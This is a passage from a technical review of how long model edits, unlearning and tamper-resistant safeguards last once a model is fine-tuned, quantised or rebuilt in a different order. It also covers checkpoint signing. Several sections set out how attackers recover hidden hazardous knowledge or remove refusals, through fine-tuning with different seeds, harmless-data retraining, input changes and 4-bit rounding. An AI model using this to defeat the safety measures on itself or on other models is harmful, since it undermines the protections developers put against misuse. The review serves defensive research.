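When an edit fades, the model may return to its original answer or give a third one. Wen and Zhang edited a model to name Apple instead of Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. After two passes through the web text, the model's leading answer was Intel, followed by Nokia and Google. Cheng and colleagues edited a model's answer for where an engraver worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after further training the model answered London. In another of their examples, the original answer returned.

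Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME erases the old knowledge well, but other evidence points to suppression. Holmov and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, find that ROME and MEMIT write an amplified signal to the residual stream, which draws the attention of later layers and keeps the model from producing the old fact. According to *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), masking less than a tenth of the edited weights reversed more than 70 per cent of edits that were not used to choose the mask. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) reports recovering 80 per cent of the original facts in a held-out set by changing only the model's input. If someone edits a model to delete personal information, a wrong answer after fine-tuning therefore does not prove that the information is gone.

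Some failed edits began to work after fine-tuning. One edit was meant to make a model give "English" as the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, but the model answered "United States" until it was fine-tuned. In GPT2-XL, full fine-tuning raised the overall success of 1,000 MEMIT edits on zsRE by more than three points. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the edits that began to work late had common words as targets, as did many edits that lasted, while lost edits more often had rare ones such as "Lecanorales". They based this on selected examples and did not measure word frequency.

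Another possibility is that the edit had already made the right answer more probable, and training on short answers then made a competing answer of the wrong type less probable, such as a country when the question called for a language. In the control, the same full training lowered an unedited GPT2-XL's score from 32.8 to 18.0 per cent. This fits the explanation, since it makes it unlikely that the new answers came from training alone.

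### Freezing the edited layers

If fine-tuning overwrites edits, the obvious defence is to leave the edited layers out of it. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training only the edited layers or only the others, and report that training only the others destroyed more edits than training everything. That surprising result probably comes from a mix-up. Their scores for Llama-2 before training and after training all layers match, on all three measures, the scores that their appendix gives for GPT2-XL. Putting in the appendix's Llama-2 scores, with DoRA for the all-layer runs, changes the comparison:

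| Edit success (%) | Before training | All layers trained | Only edited layers trained | Only other layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 100 AlphaEdit edits, as published | 96.0 | 98.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| Llama-2, 100 AlphaEdit edits, with appendix scores | 100.0 | 61.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| Llama-2, 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, as published | 100.0 | 90.6 | 57.8 | 60.3 |
| Llama-2, 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, with appendix scores | 99.1 | 56.9 | 57.8 | 60.3 |
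| GPT-J, 100 MEMIT edits | 99.1 | 89.9 | 95.8 | 86.4 |

On the corrected figures, freezing the edited layers helped Llama-2 a little, by 11 points with 100 edits and 3 with 1,000, but made things slightly worse in GPT-J. Even with those layers frozen, Llama-2 lost 28 of 100 points in one case and 39 of 99 in the other. None of the edited weights had changed, so the reversal fraction is exactly zero. This is an even clearer case than the refusal experiments of an edit that stays in the weights while its effect on behaviour fades.

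Wen and Zhang had more success with freezing. They edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and trained only the layers after the 40th. The edited facts then lasted as well as facts learned in pre-training. When they trained only five consecutive layers, edits to layer 10 survived worst if those five were centred on layer 10.

The two results are compatible. Freezing only the edited layers protects the edited matrix, but fine-tuning can still change the layers that produce the key and those that read the value. Training only the last layers leaves the key, the edited matrix and most of the path to the output unchanged. However, the model then needs more passes through the data to learn the same amount, and has less room for new knowledge. This method also can't help once edits occupy every layer.

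### What carries over to safety edits

A fact edit inserts an answer for particular keys. If training moves a key from k to k + Δk while the edited matrix W' stays frozen, the matrix returns v + W'Δk instead of v, which may no longer produce the answer. A projection edit doesn't have this weakness, because changes in earlier layers can't make a frozen, projected matrix write along the removed direction again.

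Edits that add a safeguard are more like inserted facts. The output that ROSI adds, for instance, depends on the incoming activation, so training earlier layers can weaken or strengthen it. The same reasoning may help explain why UCE's erasures lasted, since the matrices it edits receive their keys directly from the text encoder, and those keys stay the same unless someone trains the encoder.

Alternative pathways through later layers could undermine both kinds of edit. Freezing is also harder to apply to a full projection edit, because freezing every edited matrix would prevent a large part of the network from being trained.

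## Hazardous knowledge that further training brings back

Developers sometimes want a model to lose a whole field of knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. Unlearning methods can lower a model's score on questions about the field almost to chance. But further training usually raises the score again, even when the training text doesn't contain the answers. The best evidence of lasting removal comes from models that were never trained on the material.

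### Why developers delete knowledge, and how they measure it

Most chat models contain hazardous knowledge but refuse to discuss it. Users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* for removing the knowledge through unlearning, so that jailbreaks cannot extract it. They had in mind companies that run a model on their own servers and can apply unlearning before offering the model to customers.

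Durable unlearning matters more when a developer publishes a model's weights, and it is also harder to achieve. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasons. Users can switch off any filter outside the model and fine-tune away the safeguards inside it, and nobody can monitor how they use the model or recall the copies. OpenAI could withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users in 2025, but it can't withdraw its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

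The usual benchmark is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of several thousand expert-written questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives a score of about 25 per cent. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, Li and colleagues ask about knowledge that is close to the hazardous material or a step towards it. They held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and the two models they tested scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows.

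### How RMU changes the weights

Li and colleagues published the benchmark with an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It is a short round of fine-tuning that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text and leaves them alone on ordinary text. Let h(t) be the activation for token t at one chosen layer, and h_0(t) the same activation in the original model. Training minimises

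average of ||h(t) - c u||² over hazardous text + α × average of ||h(t) - h_0(t)||² over ordinary text

Here u is a fixed random direction, c is a large number, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term moves every hazardous activation towards the same meaningless point, far from where activations normally lie, so the later layers can't use them. The second term keeps all other activations close to where they were.

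| WMDP and general scores (%) | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU removed 84 per cent of Zephyr's above-chance biology score and lowered its general knowledge score by one point. The damage was concentrated in neighbouring subjects. With the first version of the method, Zephyr's score on a general virology test fell from 52.4 to 22.9 per cent, while its college biology score barely changed. RMU is still a standard point of comparison, for example in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

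The Center for AI Safety claims on its web page introducing the work, *The WMDP Benchmark*, that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge from the model "altogether". I don't think RMU, the unlearning method, could do that. It updates only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it, so whatever the other layers store about viruses is still there.

Li and colleagues had two pieces of evidence that the knowledge had been removed. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's activations could hardly identify the right answers, and an automated jailbreak attack on two prompts failed. Both results are consistent with a model whose weights still hold the knowledge but whose activations don't show it. In the paper's appendix, further training restored the cybersecurity score of an unlearned Mistral-7B, which also suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights. The text describes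 the training material as ordinary computing text, but the caption describes it as the hazardous text itself. If the text is right, the model could hardly have learned the answers from that material.

### Hidden or absent?

If someone trains a model on virology and it then answers questions on the subject, it may simply have learned the material again, so relearning alone doesn't show that the knowledge was hidden. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) introduces a test that rules out this explanation.

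Suppose a model should forget that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Under a strict definition, unlearning has removed this fact if the weights would have come out the same, apart from random variation, had the true year been 1949. If the weights would differ, they still contain the answer, whatever the model outputs when asked.

To test for this, the researchers take a set of facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Knowing when Pac-Man came out, for example, doesn't help the model date a Spanish coronation. They have the model unlearn all of the facts, then train it again on most of them and ask about the rest. If the model gets the untrained facts right, it must have kept them through the unlearning.

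Training on some facts can bring back others because unlearning hides them together. Suppose two questions produce the activations (1, 2) and (2, 1), and unlearning moves them to (11, 2) and (12, 1). A model that learns to subtract 10 from the first coordinate to answer one question can then answer the other too. RMU doesn't shift all activations by the same amount, but it trains one change for the whole field, so a shared repair is plausible.

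Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods on Llama 3 8B. Gradient difference makes the unwanted text less probable while maintaining performance on other text, and the third method trains the model on wrong answers. They used historical dates, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on facts left out of the further training, divided by the original model's accuracy on those facts after the same training. It was at least 88 per cent for every method on all three sets. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU had severely damaged the model's general abilities, further training recovered most of the historical dates.

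The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scores 65 per cent, a model that knows nothing and scores 25 per cent by guessing has a recovery rate of 38 per cent. A recovery rate of 88 per cent then means a score of about 57 per cent, which is 80 per cent of the original model's margin above chance.

The result was different for knowledge the model had just learned. Deeb and Roger taught it the birth years of invented people and then had it unlearn them. Recovery stayed high after RMU but was below 35 per cent after the other two methods. A model that had never seen any of the birth years got up to 31.2 per cent right after the same training, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything. An earlier draft reported that the birth years came back here too, but some names in its data had appeared twice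 with different dates. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes them easy to erase. Some benchmarks test unlearning on newly taught facts, so they may overestimate how well it works on what a model learned in pre-training.

Although the test can prove that knowledge is hidden, passing it doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. A method that hid each fact in a different place might pass, because restoring one fact would leave the others hidden. To see how serious this problem was, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still held the knowledge. They taught the birth years to the first half of the layers, froze those layers, and trained only the second half to suppress some of the years while still giving others. Accuracy on the suppressed years fell to 35 per cent. Retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back to 83 per cent, so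 the test can detect fairly selective hiding.

They did not measure whether the retraining reversed the weight changes or bypassed them, so it isn't known whether unlearning fails the same way Glass and colleagues' refusal edit did.

### Training against simulated attackers

If fine-tuning undoes unlearning, a developer can include fine-tuning in the unlearning process. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this with a method called TAR. It begins with an ordinary unlearned model. At every step, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy to recover the knowledge, and TAR adjusts the original weights θ so that the attacked copy does badly:

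minimise λ_1 × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_2 × L_retain(θ)

L_TR is low when the attacked copy is uncertain about dangerous text, and L_retain is low when the model still does well on everything else. Tamirisa and colleagues had also tried maximizing the attacker's loss, but this hampered the attacker only at the start of the attack.

Calculating the exact gradient would require backpropagating through every step of the attack. TAR instead treats the attacker's change to the weights as a constant U, so that attack(θ) = θ + U. It computes the gradient of the loss at θ + U and uses it to update θ. This ignores how U would change if the attacker started from different weights, which matters because the aim is to find weights from which attackers make poor progress.

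Tamirisa and colleagues report that their safeguard is far more resistant than 12 earlier ones, on average across up to 26 attacks. They claim in one version of the paper that it withstands hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, and in another that it withstands 5,000.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three attacks from the original evaluation on the published model, running each five times and changing only the random seed. In the original evaluation, two of these attacks had left the biology score near chance and the third had raised it to about 45 per cent. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack passed 60 per cent, close to the score before unlearning. The best run is the one that matters because an attacker who fails can try again.

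Averaging over attacks hides a single successful one. If 27 attacks leave a model at 25 per cent and one takes it to 60, the average is 26. Qi and colleagues counted 28 attacks for biology, but 20 of them were versions of the same fine-tuning on the same data. In the original paper, one common kind of fine-tuning had already broken the safeguard, though the paper did not emphasise this result.

Qi and colleagues also trained the model on the harmless biology that TAR was supposed to preserve, and the dangerous knowledge largely returned. They conclude that it had been in the weights throughout. Their evidence is less conclusive than Deeb and Roger's, because general biology might help a model work out some of the WMDP answers, and they had no comparison model that lacked the knowledge from the start. But an early version of the TAR model scored above 45 per cent without any further training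 when the testers put the questions in its normal chat format and read the answers from its free text. A second version fixed this but reacted badly to harmless biology questions.

Qi and colleagues suspect that where TAR did resist fine-tuning, it did so by making the training unstable, which leaves the knowledge intact. RepNoise, an earlier safeguard that pushes harmful representations towards noise, had similar weaknesses. Deeb and Roger recovered as much knowledge from a RepNoise model as from the original, and Qi and colleagues largely restored its harmful answers by fine-tuning it on a small set of harmless examples.

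TAR still has some value, since it made some attacks fail more often. Qi and colleagues want developers to limit their claims as makers of safes do. For example, a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe resists an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. More recent work gives little reason to expect a stronger guarantee. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) argues that simple attacks can still defeat defences against fine-tuning.

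### Preparing for ordinary fine-tuning

Many developers worry less about attackers than about customers who accidentally bring back the knowledge when they fine-tune a model for their own purposes. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) addresses this case by drawing on invariant risk minimisation, a technique for finding one solution that works best in several settings at once. During unlearning, the developer adds a penalty based on an unrelated fine-tuning task, which favours weights that fine-tuning on such a task would change little. Ideally, the gradient of the task's loss would be zero at the unlearned weights, so fine-tuning on that task would not change them.

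The penalty used a single unrelated dataset, but it also helped against fine-tuning on tasks it had not covered. On WMDP, the method was on average 23 per cent more robust than RMU across six fine-tuning tasks. The models learned those tasks as well as before, so the penalty evidently doesn't work just by preventing the models from learning. RMU holds up badly, however, so this improvement doesn't mean that the hazardous knowledge stayed hidden in every case. The six tasks were also on other subjects, and the penalty was not designed to cancel the gradients from training on dangerous biology.

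### Starting again from random weights

All these methods keep most of the old weights and whatever those weights store. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes discarding the old weights. The developer first suppresses the unwanted skill with RMU or a similar method, then trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. This is distillation, a common way to copy a model's abilities into another network. Because the new network learns only from the old one's outputs, knowledge that never appears in those outputs has no obvious way to transfer.

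The experiments removed language and arithmetic skills rather than hazardous knowledge. They compared how quickly three kinds of model relearned those skills: the suppressed model, its distilled copy, and, as the gold standard, a model trained from the start on data without the unwanted material.

Success depends on how thoroughly the first step suppresses the old model's knowledge. If the old model gives the right answer to a four-way question a probability of 28 per cent and each wrong answer 24 per cent, its top choice is still correct, and a network that copies these probabilities exactly will make the same choice. RMU left biology scores of 31 to 34 per cent on WMDP, above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so a copy may retain some of the knowledge. Finding out would require running Deeb and Roger's test on the copy.

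### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can remove dangerous documents from the pre-training data before training a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, filtering greatly reduces models' knowledge of biological risks and makes it harder for them to learn harmful behaviour from a few examples. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* took less than one per cent of the computation needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. O'Brien led that work and is also an author of the review, so the review's assessment is not independent.

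Retraining a model on some facts can't uncover others that were never in its weights, so a perfectly filtered model would pass Deeb and Roger's test by definition. Results on how close real filters come are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues in which filtering had no effect on gpt-oss. Differences in how developers build their filters may explain the conflicting results, but developers seldom publish enough detail to check.

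Filtering seems to work best on entire scientific fields. It does poorly on narrower scientific topics, and on tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. A model can probably learn rudeness from a few examples at any time, whereas it needs a lot of text to learn virology. Cybersecurity may be the hardest case, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues also suggest that a model might piece together dangerous knowledge from documents that each pass the filter.

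Even if filtering removes all hazardous knowledge from the training data, anyone with the model's weights and documents containing that knowledge can fine-tune the model on them or put them in the prompt.

### What durability costs

RMU uses a tiny fraction of the compute needed to pre-train a model, and so does TAR, although each TAR step includes several simulated attacks. Filtering adds less than 1% to pre-training compute if the developer decides on it before training. If the developer later discovers that the filter missed something, fixing it at the source means repeating the pre-training. Distillation, as published, took as many training steps as the original pre-training, so it requires roughly the same amount of compute again. A developer who was going to distil the model anyway would need little extra compute.

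The effort an attacker needs also matters. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the most a developer can do is make the work burdensome. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an upper limit to that burden, because an attacker willing to use a large share of C could train a model without safeguards instead. Recovering hidden knowledge takes far less effort than that, because the attacker only has to uncover it, and some of the fine-tuning that does so is the kind ordinary customers carry out. If the knowledge is absent, the attacker has to find the material and teach it to the model.

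For a finished model, the methods that need little compute mostly hide the knowledge, and those more likely to remove it need about as much compute as training the model did. A developer who can run only the low-compute methods has to assume that any later build step, including quantisation, could bring the knowledge back.

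## The order of editing, unlearning and compression

Developers usually quantise a model near the end of development, because customers run the smaller copy. Rounding the weights sometimes undoes earlier editing or unlearning. In one set of experiments, storing unlearned models in 4 bits restored most of the knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove. The better order depends on the methods, so compressing first doesn't always solve the problem.

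### Forgotten text in a 4-bit copy

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made models unlearn BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels and then quantised the models. They used gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less probable, and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats that text as an example of a bad answer. To protect the model's other knowledge, they added either ordinary training on text it should keep or a penalty for changing its predictions on that text.

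The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely each model's continuation of a passage from the novels matched the actual continuation.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on kept text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
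| NPO, with training on kept text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, with penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Across the methods with such protection, the models kept 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent at 4 bits. The 83 per cent seems to be measured against a quantised copy of the original model, since Zhang and colleagues report 89 per cent for gradient ascent with a penalty, which is 75.6 out of 85.3. The model given gradient ascent without protection still kept none of the knowledge at 4 bits, but only because the method had ruined it.

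Rounding can't add passages from a novel to a model, so the passages must still have been in the weights. This is more direct evidence of hidden knowledge than relearning experiments give. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ, two quantisation methods that use a sample of general text to reduce rounding errors, gave nearly the same results as plain rounding.

Quantisation also reversed the damage that unlearning had done. Gradient ascent with extra training had lowered the model's score from 55.2 to 34.2 on news it was meant to keep. Quantising the unlearned model to 4 bits raised the score to 47.7, almost the same as the quantised original model's score of 48.2.

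### How rounding loses a small change

Plain rounding to N bits uses a grid whose step depends on the largest weight in the group:

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N-1)

If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves one weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 at 4 bits, and the change is lost. At 8 bits they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so the change survives.

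But a weight that moves from 36 to 39 crosses the boundary at 37.5, so 4-bit rounding turns a change of 3 into a change of 25. *QUAIL* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method designed for quantisation, says that changes smaller than half a step are at serious risk of vanishing. If the weights are spread evenly between grid points, the chance of crossing a boundary is the size of the change divided by the step, here 3/25 or 12 per cent. Rounding enlarges the change about eightfold in the weights that cross and removes it in the rest, so the average change over many weights is still 3.

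Rounding thus makes an update erratic without shrinking it on average. If every weight is meant to change by a hundredth of a rounding step, about one weight in a hundred moves by a full step and the rest stay put. Unlearning usually makes small changes, because developers choose low learning rates to protect the model's other abilities, and the noise from rounding may well obscure these changes.

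Larger changes to the weights should survive compression better. Zhang and colleagues tried much higher learning rates, but only on the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the unwanted text. With gradient ascent and a penalty, the score on the novels was almost the same at full precision (16.6) and 4 bits (16.4). But the method could severely damage the model. In the version with training on kept text, the full-precision model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2 per cent. *KUDA* (2026) reports an unlearning method that still worked at 8 and 4 bits, though the model lost some general usefulness at 4 bits.

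Glass and colleagues did not test quantisation in their experiments on projection edits, but noted that it might be at least as destructive as fine-tuning. To estimate its effect on the weights, suppose that the largest weight in a group is four times the weights' standard deviation, so that a 4-bit step, Δ, is half a standard deviation. The rounding errors then have a standard deviation of Δ/√12, or about 0.14 times that of the weights. If the original matrix wrote about as strongly along d as along any other direction, the recovery ratio after rounding would be about 0.14, far above the 0.004 that Glass and colleagues measured after fine-tuning.

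The reversal fraction would still be close to zero, because the errors are mostly unrelated to the row that the edit removed. The model would write noise along d instead of the old signal. Whether the behaviour returned would depend on how later layers responded to that noise.

### Censorship that returned at 8 bits

Perplexity made *R1 1776* by further training the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter variant by generating requests about many topics and recording which topics the model usually refused to discuss. The 8-bit copy refused ten clusters of politically sensitive topics, while the 16-bit version refused none.

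A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the quantised version, although its developers had evaluated the unquantised one. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Perplexity describes a multilingual test set of over 1,000 examples for the full 671-billion-parameter model, but even a thorough test can't detect changes that happen to the model afterwards.

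Rager and colleagues print one refusal, about Tiananmen Square, in which the 8-bit model skipped its reasoning and went straight to an apology. The related DeepSeek-R1-70B had done the same in 96 per cent of its refusals. This suggests that quantisation had brought back the old censorship, rather than simply making the model more likely to refuse in general.

Zhang and colleagues found almost no return of unlearned knowledge at 8 bits, so Rager and colleagues' result needs another explanation. The cause may be a few unusually large weights, because the rounding step depends on the range of the weights as well as the number of bits. If most weights in a group are around 1 but one is 100, an 8-bit step is 0.78 and nearly all the others round to a few values. This is a guess, since Rager and colleagues did not trace the cause in the weights.

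### Does compression belong before or after the other steps?

Another common kind of compression is pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations of compression, fact editing and unlearning, mainly on Llama-3 8B. They ran each pair of steps in both orders and defined two measures. For steps A and B and a score s between 0 and 1, they are

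order sensitivity = |s(A then B) - s(B then A)|

order-free error = 1 - max[s(A then B), s(B then A)]

Order sensitivity measures how much the order matters, and order-free error measures how far the better order falls short of a perfect score. When the researchers vary a setting, such as the share of weights pruned, each order gives a curve of scores. Order sensitivity is the area between the two curves, and order-free error is the area above whichever curve is higher at each setting. The researchers' written definition of order-free error uses the maximum of the two scores, but their printed formula uses the minimum. The published values follow the maximum. For example, MEMIT edits combined with Wanda, a pruning method, scored 0.70 in one order and 0.95 in the other, and the published error is 0.05, which is 1 minus the higher score.

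The table shows the success of fact edits on zsRE, averaged over ten batches of 50 facts. The first number in each cell is for editing before compressing, and the second is for compressing before editing. SparseGPT is another pruning method. Both pruning methods removed 25 per cent of the weights.

| Compression | Direct fine-tuning | LoRA | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.79 / 0.44 | 0.58 / 0.21 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
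| AWQ, 4 bits | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Wanda | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 0.95 | 0.70 / 0.95 |
| SparseGPT | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.91 |

Editing first works better with GPTQ, with an order sensitivity of 0.36 when the editor is fine-tuning and 0.37 when it is LoRA. Compressing first works better with AWQ for those two editors, by 0.04 and 0.08, and the order barely matters for MEMIT.

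In the "compression first" runs, Kolbeinsson and colleagues usually had to decompress the model before editing it and compress it again afterwards, so editing wasn't the last step. The first quantisation leaves every weight on a grid point. If the second uses the same grid, it undoes any edit that moves a weight by less than half a step. For example, a weight edited from 25 to 28 returns to 25 if that is still the nearest grid point. A weight that started between grid points has some chance of crossing a rounding boundary after an equally small edit. This could explain why GPTQ did so badly when it came first. The explanation fits AWQ only if its second grid differed from the first, which is possible because AWQ rescales weights before rounding.

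The largest gap in edit success between orders for MEMIT was 0.24, when Wanda pruned 25 per cent of the weights. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 58.9 per cent in one order and 59.2 in the other, so it did not reveal the lost edits. Kolbeinsson and colleagues rightly conclude that a general test can't replace a test of the edit itself. But the 0.24 gap is also the least convincing, because it almost disappeared when Wanda pruned 35 per cent of the weights. Edit success was then 0.85 and 0.86, and it is odd that heavier pruning should destroy fewer edits. The gap was also 0.00 in Mistral 7B and 0.01 in Yi 1.5 9B, so the 0.24 may be specific to one configuration.

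Heavier pruning gives better evidence that order matters. When Wanda pruning removed 45 per cent of the weights after direct fine-tuning, edit success was 0.65, compared with 0.94 when pruning came first. For LoRA, the figures were 0.37 and 0.74. Presumably, editing an already pruned model stores the fact in the weights that remain.

### Unlearning and compression

For unlearning, compressing first more often does harm. On WMDP, the original Llama-3 8B scored 0.58, and guessing would give 0.25, so lower scores are better:

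| Compression | RMU first | RMU second | Gradient difference first | Gradient difference second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Wanda, 25 per cent | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| SparseGPT, 25 per cent | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Unlearning first is clearly better for RMU with GPTQ and for gradient difference with either pruning method. With AWQ, the order again makes little difference. Gradient difference with GPTQ is an exception if general knowledge also counts, because unlearning first lowered the WMDP score by 0.03 more than compressing first did, but left the MMLU score at 0.32 instead of 0.56.

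None of the models put through RMU or gradient difference and then quantized to 4 bits recovered the hazardous knowledge, whereas Zhang's models did recover what they had unlearned. Larger weight changes may be the reason, since Kolbeinsson and colleagues ran gradient difference at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the peak rate in the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used. The tests also differed, as Kolbeinsson and colleagues used multiple-choice questions while Zhang and colleagues checked whether models could recite a novel.

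For all three steps, Kolbeinsson and colleagues recommend in an appendix compressing early, then unlearning, then editing, which contradicts their main advice to unlearn before compressing. Their WMDP results with Wanda (compression), RMU (unlearning) and MEMIT (editing) favour the main advice. Lower scores indicate more unlearning, and the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B averaged 26.7 per cent in the three orders that put RMU before Wanda, compared with 31.0 per cent in the other three. The base model showed a smaller gap in the same direction, 28.1 per cent against 29.9.

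### What a fixed build order has to specify

No single order is best for every model and method, but a developer can find one that works and repeat it exactly. Repeating it requires a more detailed record than "edited, then quantised".

The record has to start with the exact parent checkpoint, because the same steps can give different results in two versions of a model. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied RMU, MEMIT and Wanda in that order, 95 per cent of the edits worked in the base Llama-3 8B but only 75 per cent in its instruction-tuned version. A model's name is not enough to identify the checkpoint, especially if the publisher later replaces the file.

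The description of a build should then list every step in order, including conversions, with its method, settings and data. If a model was quantised with GPTQ, converted back, edited with MEMIT and quantised again, "GPTQ, then MEMIT" would be misleading because it omits the final quantisation, which rounded the edited weights.

The record of a direction edit has to include the checkpoint, layer and prompts the developer used to measure the direction, and the checkpoint that received the edit. Without these details, someone repeating the build could measure the direction at the wrong checkpoint or layer and get a different edit from the same formula. The two checkpoints can differ. Refusal directions drift during fine-tuning, yet Chhabra and colleagues got better results on a fine-tuned model with the original model's direction than with a newly measured one.

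Adapters need an entry of their own. A LoRA update often sits in a separate file, as the matrices B and A, until someone merges it into the weights. If a developer projects d out of the base weights and merges the adapter afterwards, the result is

W - d d^T W + cBA

where c is the adapter's scaling factor. The model can then write c d^T BA along the direction that the edit had cleared. Merging first and projecting second removes this component. So does replacing B with B - d d^T B before the merge, which suits a service that keeps adapters separate and switches between them. The record should also give c, since the same two matrices with a different factor make a different model.

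Finally, the record has to include the numerical precision of every stage, including that of the file users will run. "8-bit" is too vague, because the size of the rounding step depends on how the quantiser groups the weights, and the results of methods such as GPTQ and AWQ also depend on the sample text used for calibration. Saving the edited weights can introduce rounding error too. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only two or three significant digits, so a mathematically exact projection leaves a small residue along d when the developer saves the result.

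A developer can put all of this in a signed attestation, but has to decide on the contents first.

### Making the edit last

A projection edit applied after all training and merging also removes any component along d that those steps added, and no later update in the developer's own build can restore it. This protection ends when someone else fine-tunes the published weights, and it is incomplete if the developer still has to quantise the model.

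Applying an edit last does not make it effective either. Nadaf's projections on finished models barely changed the preference for misaligned answers, although no training followed them. ROSI protected refusals much better when Abu Shairah and colleagues applied it before LoRA training than after. In the three-step experiments on the instruction-tuned Llama, the two orders that ended with MEMIT gave edit success of 87 and 86 per cent, while three of the other four gave 92 to 99 per cent.

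A later edit can also undo unlearning. After unlearning with gradient difference, Llama-3 8B's WMDP score was 0.26, almost at chance. Kolbeinsson and colleagues then used LoRA to edit batches of 50 ordinary facts, and the score rose to 0.54, close to the original 0.58. Editing with MEMIT or direct fine-tuning left it below 0.30. The LoRA edits had a perfect success score, so a developer who tested only those edits would have missed the rise in the WMDP score.

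## Signed checkpoints and what a signature proves

A developer who has chosen a build order and recorded every step still has to convince other people that the files they downloaded came from that build. A digital signature helps by showing who vouched for the files and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't show that a safety edit works, and it no longer applies once someone fine-tunes, merges or quantises the model again.

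### From files to a signature

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a signature format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) in June 2025. People from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the work. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration file and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. OMS covers them all with one signature (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

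The signing tool first computes a hash of each file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash identifies the file. The tool then lists the file names and their hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. It saves the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.

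To verify the model, a user's tool checks the signature on the manifest and then hashes the downloaded files again. If any hash differs from the one in the manifest, verification fails. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends that users repeat this check just before they load the model into memory, since someone could change the files after the download.

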